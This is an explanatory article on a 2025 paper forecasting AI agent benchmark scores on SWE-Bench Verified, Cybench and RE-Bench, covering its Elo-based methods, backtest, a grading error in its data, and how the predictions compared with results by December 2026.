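# Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities (Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn, 2025): methods, predictions and outcomes

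## What the paper set out to predict, and what forecasters had before it

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to track what AI systems can do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of future AI agents in three fields: software repair, computer security and machine-learning research. Their best-known prediction was that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems.

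The paper came out on 21 February 2025 and was revised on 3 March. Govind Pimpale and Axel Højmark ran all the experiments and analyses. Both belonged to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Højmark also worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo supervised. Scheurer had the original idea for the project, and Højmark had the idea of using chat ratings, which the final forecasts are based on.

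### Agents, scaffolds and the frontier

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) break each turn into three parts. The model reads its record of the task so far and writes a command, other software runs that command on an isolated computer, and the output goes into the record for the next turn. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

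The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and limits. Pimpale and colleagues used a simple one with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and they limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens (word fragments). Other developers do much more, such as writing separate prompts for finding a bug and for testing the fix, or letting the agent try several times and keeping the best attempt. Working on the scaffold, prompts and tools to get the best performance out of a given model is called elicitation.

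An agent's score can depend as much on elicitation as on the model. With the plain scaffold, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. GPT-4's score on an easier set of similar problems ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A forecast of agent scores means little without a stated level of elicitation, so the paper gives separate low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts.

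The paper counts a model as on the frontier if no earlier model outscores it, a stricter definition than the usual "one of the most capable models available". When the paper sorts models by training compute instead of date, a model is on the frontier if no model with less compute outscores it. Frontier status therefore depends on which score is used. In the paper's data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is on the frontier for SWE-Bench Verified but not for chat ratings, because OpenAI's o1-mini had come out a month earlier with a higher rating.

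### The three benchmarks

Pimpale et al. wanted tasks with some economic value that an agent could solve only by acting, looking at the result and acting again. The tasks also had to be hard to do and easy to check.

SWE-Bench Verified is a subset of *SWE-bench*, a larger benchmark by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023). They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept 2,294 that fixed a reported problem, or "issue", and came with tests to show it. The best model they tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Some tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of those and, with the original team, released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-Bench Verified.

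In one of the 500 issues, a user of the algebra library sympy reports that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and the whole codebase, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. Graders then run two groups of tests that the agent never sees. The first group failed before the real fix and checks whether the bug is gone, while the second passed all along and checks whether anything else broke. An issue counts as resolved only if both groups pass, and the score is the share of issues resolved.

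Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that around 90% of the benchmark's fixes would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. They also estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty despite the screening, so the highest achievable score may be somewhat below 100%.

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a secret string, the flag. Zhang and colleagues graded each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In a task named MOTP, the agent gets the source code of a website whose login page asks for a username, a password and a one-time password. One file contains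 the username and password (both are "admin"), and another checks the one-time password so loosely that it accepts the value "true" instead of the right digits. An agent that spots both flaws can log in and read the flag. On every task, an agent scores 1 for the correct flag and 0 otherwise, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points of the total. In the original 2024 tests, no agent working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

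RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at the evaluation group METR released in 2024, has only seven tasks, all in machine-learning research engineering. In one, the agent gets a working script that fine-tunes a language model and must make it run faster without changing the result. The starting code scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, so a score of 0.5 means partial progress towards the expert's result, not that the agent finished half the tasks. Agents can score above 1, and the RE-Bench team's estimates of the best achievable results average 1.67. Pimpale and colleagues did not run the benchmark themselves. They got scores for eight models from METR and did not know the details of the scaffold used to produce them.

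### Two measures of general ability

The paper compares six ways of forecasting a benchmark score. Four of them use a measure of a model's general ability, either Elo or PC-1, as an intermediate step.

Elo ratings come from chess. Only the gap between two players' ratings matters, and the higher-rated player's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 200 gives about 76%.

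For language models, the "games" take place on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types any question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before learning which models they were. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million. The site first used Elo's own method, which adjusts ratings after each game. It later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes the same S-shaped relation between rating gap and win rate but estimates all the ratings together from the full set of votes. Chiang and colleagues switched because this gives better statistical estimates, though people still call the results Elo ratings.

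Forecasters can look up these Elo ratings, which have no maximum score. But the ratings hold only within the pool of models that produced them, so Pimpale and colleagues ask readers to treat any future Elo in their forecast as relative to the models available when they wrote. The ratings also come from visitors' votes on chat answers, which may be a poor guide to how well a model works through a long task. In the paper's data, o1-mini leads the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22 points, enough to win about 53% of votes, but in the plain scaffold o1-mini solved 18% of SWE-Bench Verified and Claude solved 33%.

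PC-1, the first principal component, is calculated from benchmark scores instead of votes. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so much of the table is redundant. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models, giving each model a single number. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied it to 77 openly available models and eight benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. Since every benchmark contributed to the first component, they interpreted it as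 "general capability".

PC-1 stops rising once models max out the benchmarks that go into it, and it requires every model to have a score on each of those benchmarks. Elo and PC-1 agree fairly well. In the paper's data, a linear fit between them has an R² of 0.74, meaning that one accounts for 74% of the variation in the other.

### What earlier forecasters needed to know

People have tried to extrapolate benchmark scores since at least 2020, when Lukas Finnveden used results from GPT-3 to project how later models would do. Pimpale and colleagues set out to improve on methods that all date from 2024.

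David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* related scores to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the core of his approach as

score = σ(α + β log C)

where C is training compute and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens. Owen fitted one α and one β for all developers' models together. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, this predicted the aggregate score but did not work for individual tasks.

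A single curve doesn't account for differences in how much ability developers get from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trains to the same recipe, PC-1 rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but each family had its own line. They therefore predicted performance on difficult tasks from a model's first three principal components instead of from compute. When they fitted the curves on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, their errors were much smaller than those of predictions from compute. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not yet exist, and these held up on later models such as Llama 3.1 405B. But each prediction could be made only after the new model was out and somebody had run it through the standard benchmarks. The method is therefore good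 for estimating how an existing model will do on an expensive test, but much less useful for forecasting what will exist in a year.

Sloth, a method from Polo and colleagues, can predict a model's benchmark scores before anyone trains it. It assumes that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, drive the scores on all benchmarks, and that each skill grows with model size and training data at a rate common to all model families. Sloth gives each family its own starting level, which reflects how efficiently its developer turns compute into skill. Testing one small model from the family is usually enough to estimate that level. For example, Polo and colleagues predicted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on a programming test with decent accuracy from the smaller Llama 3 models. The forecaster needs the model's parameter count and number of training tokens,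 and in most cases benchmark scores from another model in its family.

These requirements are easy to meet for open models, whose developers publish such details, but hard to meet for the closed models that usually hold the top scores. By early 2025, the training compute of most frontier models was no longer public, and developers often kept parameter counts and dataset sizes secret too. Benchmark scores for closed models were available but had gaps, and different groups had run the tests in different ways. Before a closed developer releases the first model in a new family, there are no scores from that family, so Sloth's main version cannot estimate the family's starting level.

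Pimpale and colleagues used only information that is public even for closed models, namely release date and Elo rating. They treated release date as a proxy for the combined effect of better algorithms and growing compute, which meant assuming that the combined pace of the two would hold.

The paper also forecasts how the best model at each date will score, whereas Ruan's and Polo's groups estimated how a typical model with given properties would score. It focuses on the best model because that model determines what people can automate and which new risks appear. Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues had tried something similar in 2022, when they forecast the top scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

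Finally, the paper forecast results on agent benchmarks, whereas most earlier work had dealt with question answering. This was only partly new. Ruan and colleagues had already used the results of weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and Polo and colleagues had run a similar test on AgentBench. But GPT-4 had already been released, with a full set of ordinary benchmark scores to work from, and neither group tried to predict when agents would reach a given level.

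## Six ways to extrapolate, and how they did on past models

Each of the paper's six methods uses either a model's release date or its training compute to predict a benchmark score between 0 and 1. Two predict the score directly, and the other four first estimate the model's PC-1 or Elo and predict the score from that.

### Making compute comparable

Release dates need no preparation, but raw compute can mislead. A developer can spend the same compute on a large model that reads little text or on a small model that reads a lot, and the results differ in quality. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and used them to fit a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text:

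loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. For any amount of compute, the loss is lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter. Many recent models have been trained on far more tokens than that, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

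Pimpale and colleagues correct for this with a method from David Owen's 2024 paper. They calculate a model's loss from the formula, find the least compute that could reach the same loss, and use the logarithm of that amount, the "scaled log-FLOP". For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A better balanced model, with about 34 billion parameters and 645 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10^23 operations, so the method treats the 8-billion-parameter model as having used only that much.

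This example uses the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) after they found mistakes in the original ones. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. With Hoffmann's constants, the same model would count as 2.9 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data, but the conversion depends on the constants themselves. The conversion also ignores improvements in training methods and data quality, so two models with the same N and D get the same scaled compute even if one came out three years after the other.

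### From input to score

The one-step methods use a single S-shaped curve:

y = σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the release date or the scaled log-FLOP, and y is the predicted score. The constant a sets how steeply the curve rises, and b shifts it left or right. Scores climb slowly at first, fastest around 0.5, and slowly again as they approach 1.

The authors wanted to predict the best model's score, so they fitted this curve to frontier models only. If four models in order of x score 20%, 35%, 30% and 50%, they exclude the 30% model because the one before it scored higher.

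The two-step methods put a straight line before the curve:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Here z is the model's PC-1 or its Elo rating. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is the one-step curve with a = ec and b = ed + f. The extra step therefore changes which data determine the curve's steepness and position, but not the shapes the curve can take.

The authors fitted the line only to frontier models because it is meant to predict how capable the best model will be at a given date. Developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and including those would lower the line. The S-curve converts general ability into a benchmark score. That relation should be the same for weak and strong models, so the authors fitted the curve to all of them. The weak models help show where the curve starts to rise.

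The main reason for the extra step is that there are very few frontier models, and even fewer have been run on any given agent benchmark. A one-step method can use only those few, while a two-step method can fit its line to every frontier model with an Elo rating, including those never tested as agents, and its S-curve to models well behind the frontier. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research's web summary of the paper, says this partly makes up for the small sample. However, the two-step method assumes that two models with the same rating will get about the same benchmark score, whatever else differs between them.

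Later work gives some support to the S-curve itself. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to study how the best achievable score on a benchmark depends on training compute. A more flexible curve, which can bend in several places, fitted the existing models no better than the S-curve did, and the S-curve was slightly more accurate on newer models.

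### The backtest

The three agent benchmarks were too new for a test on past data. Pimpale and colleagues turned instead to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran openly downloadable models through the same tests under the same conditions. They used 38 models and all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks, which Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes:

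- MMLU-Pro has general-knowledge questions with ten answer choices.
- GPQA has science questions at PhD level.
- MuSR has puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries.
- MATH Level 5 has the hardest problems from a set of school mathematics competitions.
- IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as "include keyword x".
- BBH is a mixture of 23 reasoning and language tasks.

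The authors used an "expanding window" with three splits. They fitted each method to the oldest models, predicted the scores of the next batch, then added that batch to the data and repeated the process. They measured error by RMSE, the square root of the average squared error. An RMSE of 0.10 means predictions typically miss by about ten percentage points.

They first checked how well each measure predicts benchmark scores when the forecaster already knows its value for the new models:

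| Measure | RMSE |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Scaled log-FLOP | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

They then tested the six complete methods on frontier models, starting from only the date or the compute:

| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Date → PC-1 → score | 0.082 |
| Date → Elo → score | 0.095 |
| Compute → PC-1 → score | 0.105 |
| Compute → score | 0.119 |
| Date → score | 0.125 |
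| Compute → Elo → score | 0.197 |

Release date is the worst of the four measures for predicting a particular model's score, because developers release both strong and weak models in any given month. The two best methods still start from release date because it predicts the score of the best available model much better, as that score has risen fairly steadily over time.

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so compute is useful for comparing all models. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, so a line fitted to older models usually predicts scores that are too low for newer ones. A line based on release dates already includes those gains, provided they continue at the same pace. Date did better than compute only in the two-step methods. In the one-step methods, compute did slightly better, but the gap of 0.006 is too small to mean much.

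The relation between compute and scores drifts more on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted their curves to one period's models, mostly a quarter's worth, and checked them on the next. For MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR and BBH, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, new models beat the curve more often than the intended 2%, and the best achievable score at a given compute kept rising. They tested only compute levels covered by the older data, so this was an easier test than a real forecast. Still, the results suggest that forecasts from compute would be too low mainly on tasks that need long chains of reasoning, which probably include fixing software and breaking into computer systems.

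The poor result for compute followed by Elo is harder to explain. One possible reason is that developers can raise a model's chat rating a good deal by fine-tuning it on conversations, which takes little compute. With so few frontier models, a couple of unusual ones could also have skewed the fitted line.

Pimpale et al. used date followed by Elo for the agent forecasts, although it came second. Closed models were missing too many benchmark scores to use PC-1, but nearly all the ones that mattered had a public Elo rating. Date followed by Elo was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the top method, a small difference that may not be real.

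### How much the backtest validates

The paper's abstract calls the chosen method "validated". The web summary, published three days later, calls it "competitive", which is the better word.

The backtest shows that Elo is a fair guide to how well open models answer questions. It didn't cover tool use or long tasks, and it left out the closed models that led the field. It may also have favored Elo, because scores on MMLU-Pro and BBH, which make up a third of the benchmarks, tend to agree with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, according to Hugging Face.

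The closest evidence on agents came from Ruan and colleagues, who accurately predicted GPT-4's agent scores. But they used three principal components, and programming ability carried a lot of weight. A forecaster who relies on an Elo rating can't give programming extra weight, because the rating is a single number.

The backtest also covered only short-range forecasts. Some of its test windows were two months long, whereas the published forecasts extended eleven months, to January 2026, and into 2027. The forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows with time, so a method could do well in the backtest and still be far off a year later. Near the middle of the S-curve, a slope error that puts the forecast off by one percentage point after two months puts it off by five or six after eleven.

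Each window contained only a few frontier models, so one or two surprising releases could have changed how the methods ranked. Low errors were also easy to achieve on some benchmarks. When Hugging Face launched the new leaderboard, most models did little better than random guessing on GPQA, and few beat random guessing on MuSR. If scores barely move, a forecaster can get close by predicting no change. The results tables don't include this naive forecast, so it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the methods.

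### A wrong score in the data

The paper's data had errors. Its table of model scores gives Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 1% on MATH Level 5, while Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model of about the same size, gets 31%. The *Qwen2.5-72B* page in the research group Epoch AI's model database lists a score of 63% on the same benchmark.

The 1% score came from how the leaderboard graded answers. A model had to finish with a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct", and the grading software marked anything else as wrong. In October 2024, a user called ChuckMcSneed asked about the low score in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model had not followed the format, so its answers did not count even when the mathematics was right.

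They had defended the rule a few weeks earlier, replying to SandInTheDunes in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. They argued that a good model should be able to copy the format of the examples in its prompt. They added that the Llama 3.1 chat models had the same problem and that nobody had corrected their scores for it. Llama's 31% may therefore be too low as well.

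Hugging Face later changed its mind and replaced its answer checker. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) announced a new one that accepts more formats and treats 1/3 and 0.333333, for example, as the same answer. The company used it to regrade all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. The average score rose by 4.66 percentage points, the scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. The Qwen figure covers many models, so this particular score of 1% may have risen to well over 2%, and the staff's reply in October explains it directly. The announcement came out on 14 February 2025, one week before the paper, whose table evidently still has the old scores.

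One wrong score can matter a lot in such a small dataset. Because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is a capable model, any sensible method would predict far more than 1%, and the backtest would count the difference as the method's error. In a batch of ten models, one miss of 0.5 gives an RMSE of 0.16 on that benchmark even if the other nine predictions are perfect. That adds 0.026 to the average over six benchmarks, about twice the gap in error between PC-1 and Elo.

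The effect on the MATH frontier is different, because a score of 1% removes Qwen from it. The frontier then looks lower than it was, and the methods aren't tested on one of its strongest models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues avoided depending on single scores by fitting a curve that 98% of models should fall below, but that requires thousands of models. With correct mathematics scores, PC-1 and Elo might well swap ranks. Date followed by Elo would probably still beat compute followed by Elo, because its error was half as large.

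## The forecasts of February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues chose a method that predicts the best Elo rating at a future date, then converts it into a benchmark score. To fit the conversion, they needed agent scores from models with known ratings.

### The agent runs

Pimpale et al. ran 17 models as agents, all with the same simple scaffold and a limit of 50 messages per run. They could use only the 14 models with Elo ratings to fit the curve relating rating to score.

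Using one scaffold for every model makes the scores comparable, but it also keeps them low. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, little more than half its score with the best public scaffold.

Anthropic got 49% from the same model with a simple scaffold that had a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. This is similar to the paper's setup, but Anthropic's engineers had worked hard on wording the tool descriptions and preventing common mistakes. For example, models sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so the editing tool accepted only full paths. Anthropic also let the model continue until it decided it was finished or filled its 200,000-token context window. Some tasks took more than 100 turns, and a 50-message limit would have cut those runs short. We can't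 tell from the two scores alone how much of the 16-point difference comes from the limit and how much from the tools.

The low-elicitation forecast therefore applies to one rather restrictive scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast combines the paper's own runs with the best scores from public leaderboards, which probably makes the curve too steep. People tend to tune scaffolds for the newest models, so the combined data are likely to contain untuned scores for weak models and tuned scores for strong ones. Some of the apparent growth in ability would then come from the extra tuning.

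RE-Bench has only a low-elicitation forecast, because METR had done little tuning. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), published nine days before the paper, explains why tuning was difficult. Engineers normally tune a scaffold on practice tasks and then test it on different ones, so that they don't fit it to the test. METR had no practice tasks for RE-Bench, and the ones it used for general agent skills didn't carry over well to machine-learning research.

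### The predictions

The table shows the scores the authors predicted for January 2026 and the dates when they expected agents to reach a high threshold. Their web summary gives 95% intervals for three of those dates.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | January 2026 | Threshold | Expected date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 | |
| SWE-Bench Verified | High | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
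| Cybench | Low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 | |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The 54% and 87% for SWE-Bench Verified come from the paper's abstract. Its introduction has 55% and 85%, perhaps from an earlier version of the fit.

The low- and high-elicitation forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified in January 2026 are 33 percentage points apart, or 165 issues, and the low forecast reaches 90% almost two years after the high one. On Cybench the gap is only 11 points, or about four of the 40 tasks, which Pimpale et al. attribute to how little attention people had paid to Cybench. If they are right, the high-elicitation forecast of 87% for SWE-Bench Verified assumes scaffolds as polished as those in a crowded public competition, while the 66% for Cybench assumes far less polish and so could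 more easily turn out too low.

The RE-Bench threshold of 1.0, the expert baseline, is a demanding standard. METR had 61 machine-learning experts attempt the tasks, and they averaged 0.64 after eight hours. The predicted 0.73 for January 2026 is already above that. (The S-curve from the backtest approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the curve for RE-Bench must have a higher ceiling.)

### A worked example

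The following example illustrates how such a forecast works, using a few models from the paper's data table. The paper's own fit uses many more.

The first step is to predict Elo from release date. The table lists GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2022 at 1106 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 at 1335, a gain of 229 points in about two years and nine months, or 83 points a year. At that pace, the best rating would reach about 1421 at the start of January 2026, 86 points above o1.

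The next step is the S-curve from Elo to SWE-Bench Verified. It becomes a straight line if each score p is replaced by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). With the plain scaffold o1 solved 34.2%, which gives log-odds of −0.65. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with an Elo of 1268, solved 16.4%, which gives −1.63. The log-odds rise by about 0.97 over the 67 rating points between the two models, or 0.0145 per point. Going another 86 points beyond o1 gives

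−0.65 + 86 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.60

and log-odds of 0.60 correspond to a score of about 65%.

Replacing Llama with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers the forecast for January 2026 to about 45%. Claude has the same rating, 1268, but it solved 26.9% of the issues, so the log-odds rise by only 0.0052 per point. The forecast drops because the curve extends the improvement up to o1 into the future, and that improvement is smaller when it starts from a better agent.

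The effect on threshold dates is larger. The curve reaches 90% in spring 2027 with Llama and in summer 2031 with Claude.

The paper's low-elicitation forecast of 54% lies between the two results. Fitting the curve to 14 models reduces the influence of any one of them, but a chat rating still leaves a lot of agent skill unexplained. Visitors to Chatbot Arena rated Llama and Claude equally, yet Claude solved about 1.6 times as many issues.

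Later evidence suggests that the rating misses some of what makes models good at agent tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a newer and broader set of benchmark scores, and again finds one large component, general capability, that accounts for about half the variation. A second, much smaller component separates models that are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the highest values on it, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are among the lowest. The second component is uncorrelated with the first by construction, so a measure of general capability alone can't predict it.

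This is only modest support, because Epoch AI found the second component to be of borderline statistical significance, and SWE-Bench Verified isn't among the benchmarks with the most weight in it. But it fits the pattern in the paper's data, where Claude models do better as agents than expected from their chat ratings.

### What the intervals cover

Pimpale and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their threshold dates by bootstrapping, a standard way to measure how much a result depends on the particular data used. They drew models at random from the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample was as large as the original. Some models appeared more than once and others not at all. They then fitted the forecast to this sample and recorded when the curve crossed the threshold. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the dates as the interval.

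With 14 models, any given one is missing from about 35% of such samples. Replacing Llama with Claude in the example above is a rough version of the same test, and it moved the date by four years. This sensitivity helps explain why the published intervals are so wide. The RE-Bench interval, based on scores for only eight models, covers nearly eight years.

The intervals are also lopsided. For SWE-Bench Verified, the high-elicitation interval starts five months before the expected date and ends 18 months after it. This happens because the waiting time is the remaining rise in log-odds divided by the rate of increase. If the log-odds have to rise by 2 and are rising by 2 a year, the wait is one year. Doubling the rate shortens the wait by six months, but halving it lengthens the wait by a year.

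Bootstrapping refits a curve to resampled data. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that this understates the uncertainty of a forecast, because it ignores the scatter of new observations around the curve and can't reveal that the curve has the wrong shape.

One of their own experiments shows how misleading the second problem can be. They fitted Hoffmann's loss formula to small image-recognition models, many of which had been trained on the same images repeatedly, which the formula was not designed for. They then used it to predict the results of longer training runs. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.4. This error hardly changed when they refitted the formula to 200 bootstrap samples, so the refits agreed closely even though they were all wrong.

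Both problems apply to the agent forecasts. Even if the S-curve is right on average, the best model in a given month may be an unusually good agent for its rating, like Claude, or an unusually poor one, like Llama. All 10,000 fits also assume that Elo ratings will keep rising in a straight line and that a given rating will correspond to the same agent score in 2027 as in 2024. If either assumption fails, resampling the old data will not reveal it. A threshold date is therefore more likely to fall outside its interval than the nominal 5%.

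### Why some of the authors expected higher scores

Pimpale and colleagues wrote that readers should be very unsure of the forecasts because there are so few frontier models. They added that their three benchmarks leave out much of what agents do, including web browsing and general computer use. Their other two caveats suggest that the forecasts are too low.

The first concerns reasoning models. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. With o1 and its successors, they also used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models make better use of inference compute, the computing power used while a model is running. Only a few of the models in the paper's data, such as o1 and o1-mini, were reasoning models, so the fitted trends mostly reflect progress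 from pre-training.

Reasoning models could make the forecast too low at either step. Elo ratings might start to rise faster than 83 points a year. Or developers might train models directly on agent tasks, which would raise agent scores more than chat ratings, so a model rated 1421 in 2026 would solve more issues than the old curve predicts. For these reasons, some of the authors thought the estimates were too conservative, and the paper's summary says that even the high-elicitation forecasts may be too low.

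On RE-Bench, extra inference compute can raise scores substantially even without better models. METR often gave agents several separate attempts at a task and kept the best result. In its test of DeepSeek-V3, an eight-hour budget meant 16 attempts of 30 minutes each. With 16 hours, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as o1 did in one hour. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers had expected the benefit of further attempts to fade quickly. Instead, scores kept rising as they added more. Progress within a single long attempt usually levels off, but on most RE-Bench tasks an agent can see its score as it works, so it can try many times and submit the best result. A forecast such as 0.73 therefore depends on how much time and how many attempts the agents get.

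The second caveat is weak elicitation. The authors put little effort into their scaffold and expected that many improvements were possible, even beyond the best public results. For example, they cite METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which studied how well agents speed up kernels, the small low-level programs that do the calculations inside AI models. In the original tests, which used very simple scaffolding, the best results from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made the code only 1.05 times as fast on average. METR built a better agent around the same three models and made the code 1.81 times as fast.

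That agent made eight attempts in parallel and often started new ones from the fastest code so far. It made up to 300 attempts per problem, or 40 with the more expensive o1. The project took about four weeks of one engineer's time. Part of the gain came from spending more on inference, up to $35 per problem compared with about $1 in the original tests, so it can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. METR had also removed some flawed problems and added harder ones, so the two averages are only roughly comparable. Still, a small team had gotten much better results from models that were already on the market.

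Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Verified left less room for high scores to exceed the forecast. The S-curve assumes that scores can approach 100%, so it could overestimate progress near that limit even if the forecast underestimated the agents' abilities.

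## What the benchmarks showed by December 2026

The best-known forecast, 87% on SWE-Bench Verified in January 2026, was six points too high. All the other forecasts for that month were too low, most by much more than six points.

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had also asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025, including those on all three of the paper's benchmarks. Epoch AI later compared the predictions with the results. The table shows the paper's forecasts alongside the survey's median predictions and those results.

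| Benchmark | Elicitation | Paper's forecast | Survey median | Result | Paper's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | High | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Low | 54% | | 74–77% | 20–23 points too low |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 62% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | | 82% | 27 points too low |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

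### How good the comparisons are

The closest match to the paper's plain scaffold on SWE-Bench Verified is mini-SWE-agent, a small program that gives every model the same prompt and a single tool, a command line. The benchmark's maintainers use it for their "bash-only" leaderboard and say on the SWE-bench site that they do not tune it for higher scores. In July 2025 SWE-bench announced that mini-SWE-agent had reached 65%, passing the 54% forecast six months early. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, put Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at 74% that December. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that the maintainers then reran the current models and Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%.

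A difference of two or three points on this benchmark means little, because scores for the same model vary by that much between runs. GPT-5.2 got 72.8% in the maintainers' run and 75.8% in a run by the testing company Vals AI, though both used mini-SWE-agent.

The Cybench result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The model solved 82% of the tasks on a single attempt, averaged over repeated trials, but Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks. Including the missing task would put the score between 80% and 82.5%. Three months later, Anthropic reported 79% for the same model on a slightly different subset, and using that score would reduce the high-elicitation error to 13 points. The table uses the same result for both Cybench forecasts because Anthropic's setup was fairly plain, with a code editor and several terminals on a Linux system with standard hacking tools.

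If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 a little later, the 66% forecast might have looked accurate, or even slightly high. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out only two months before Opus 4.5, scored 60% on the same test.

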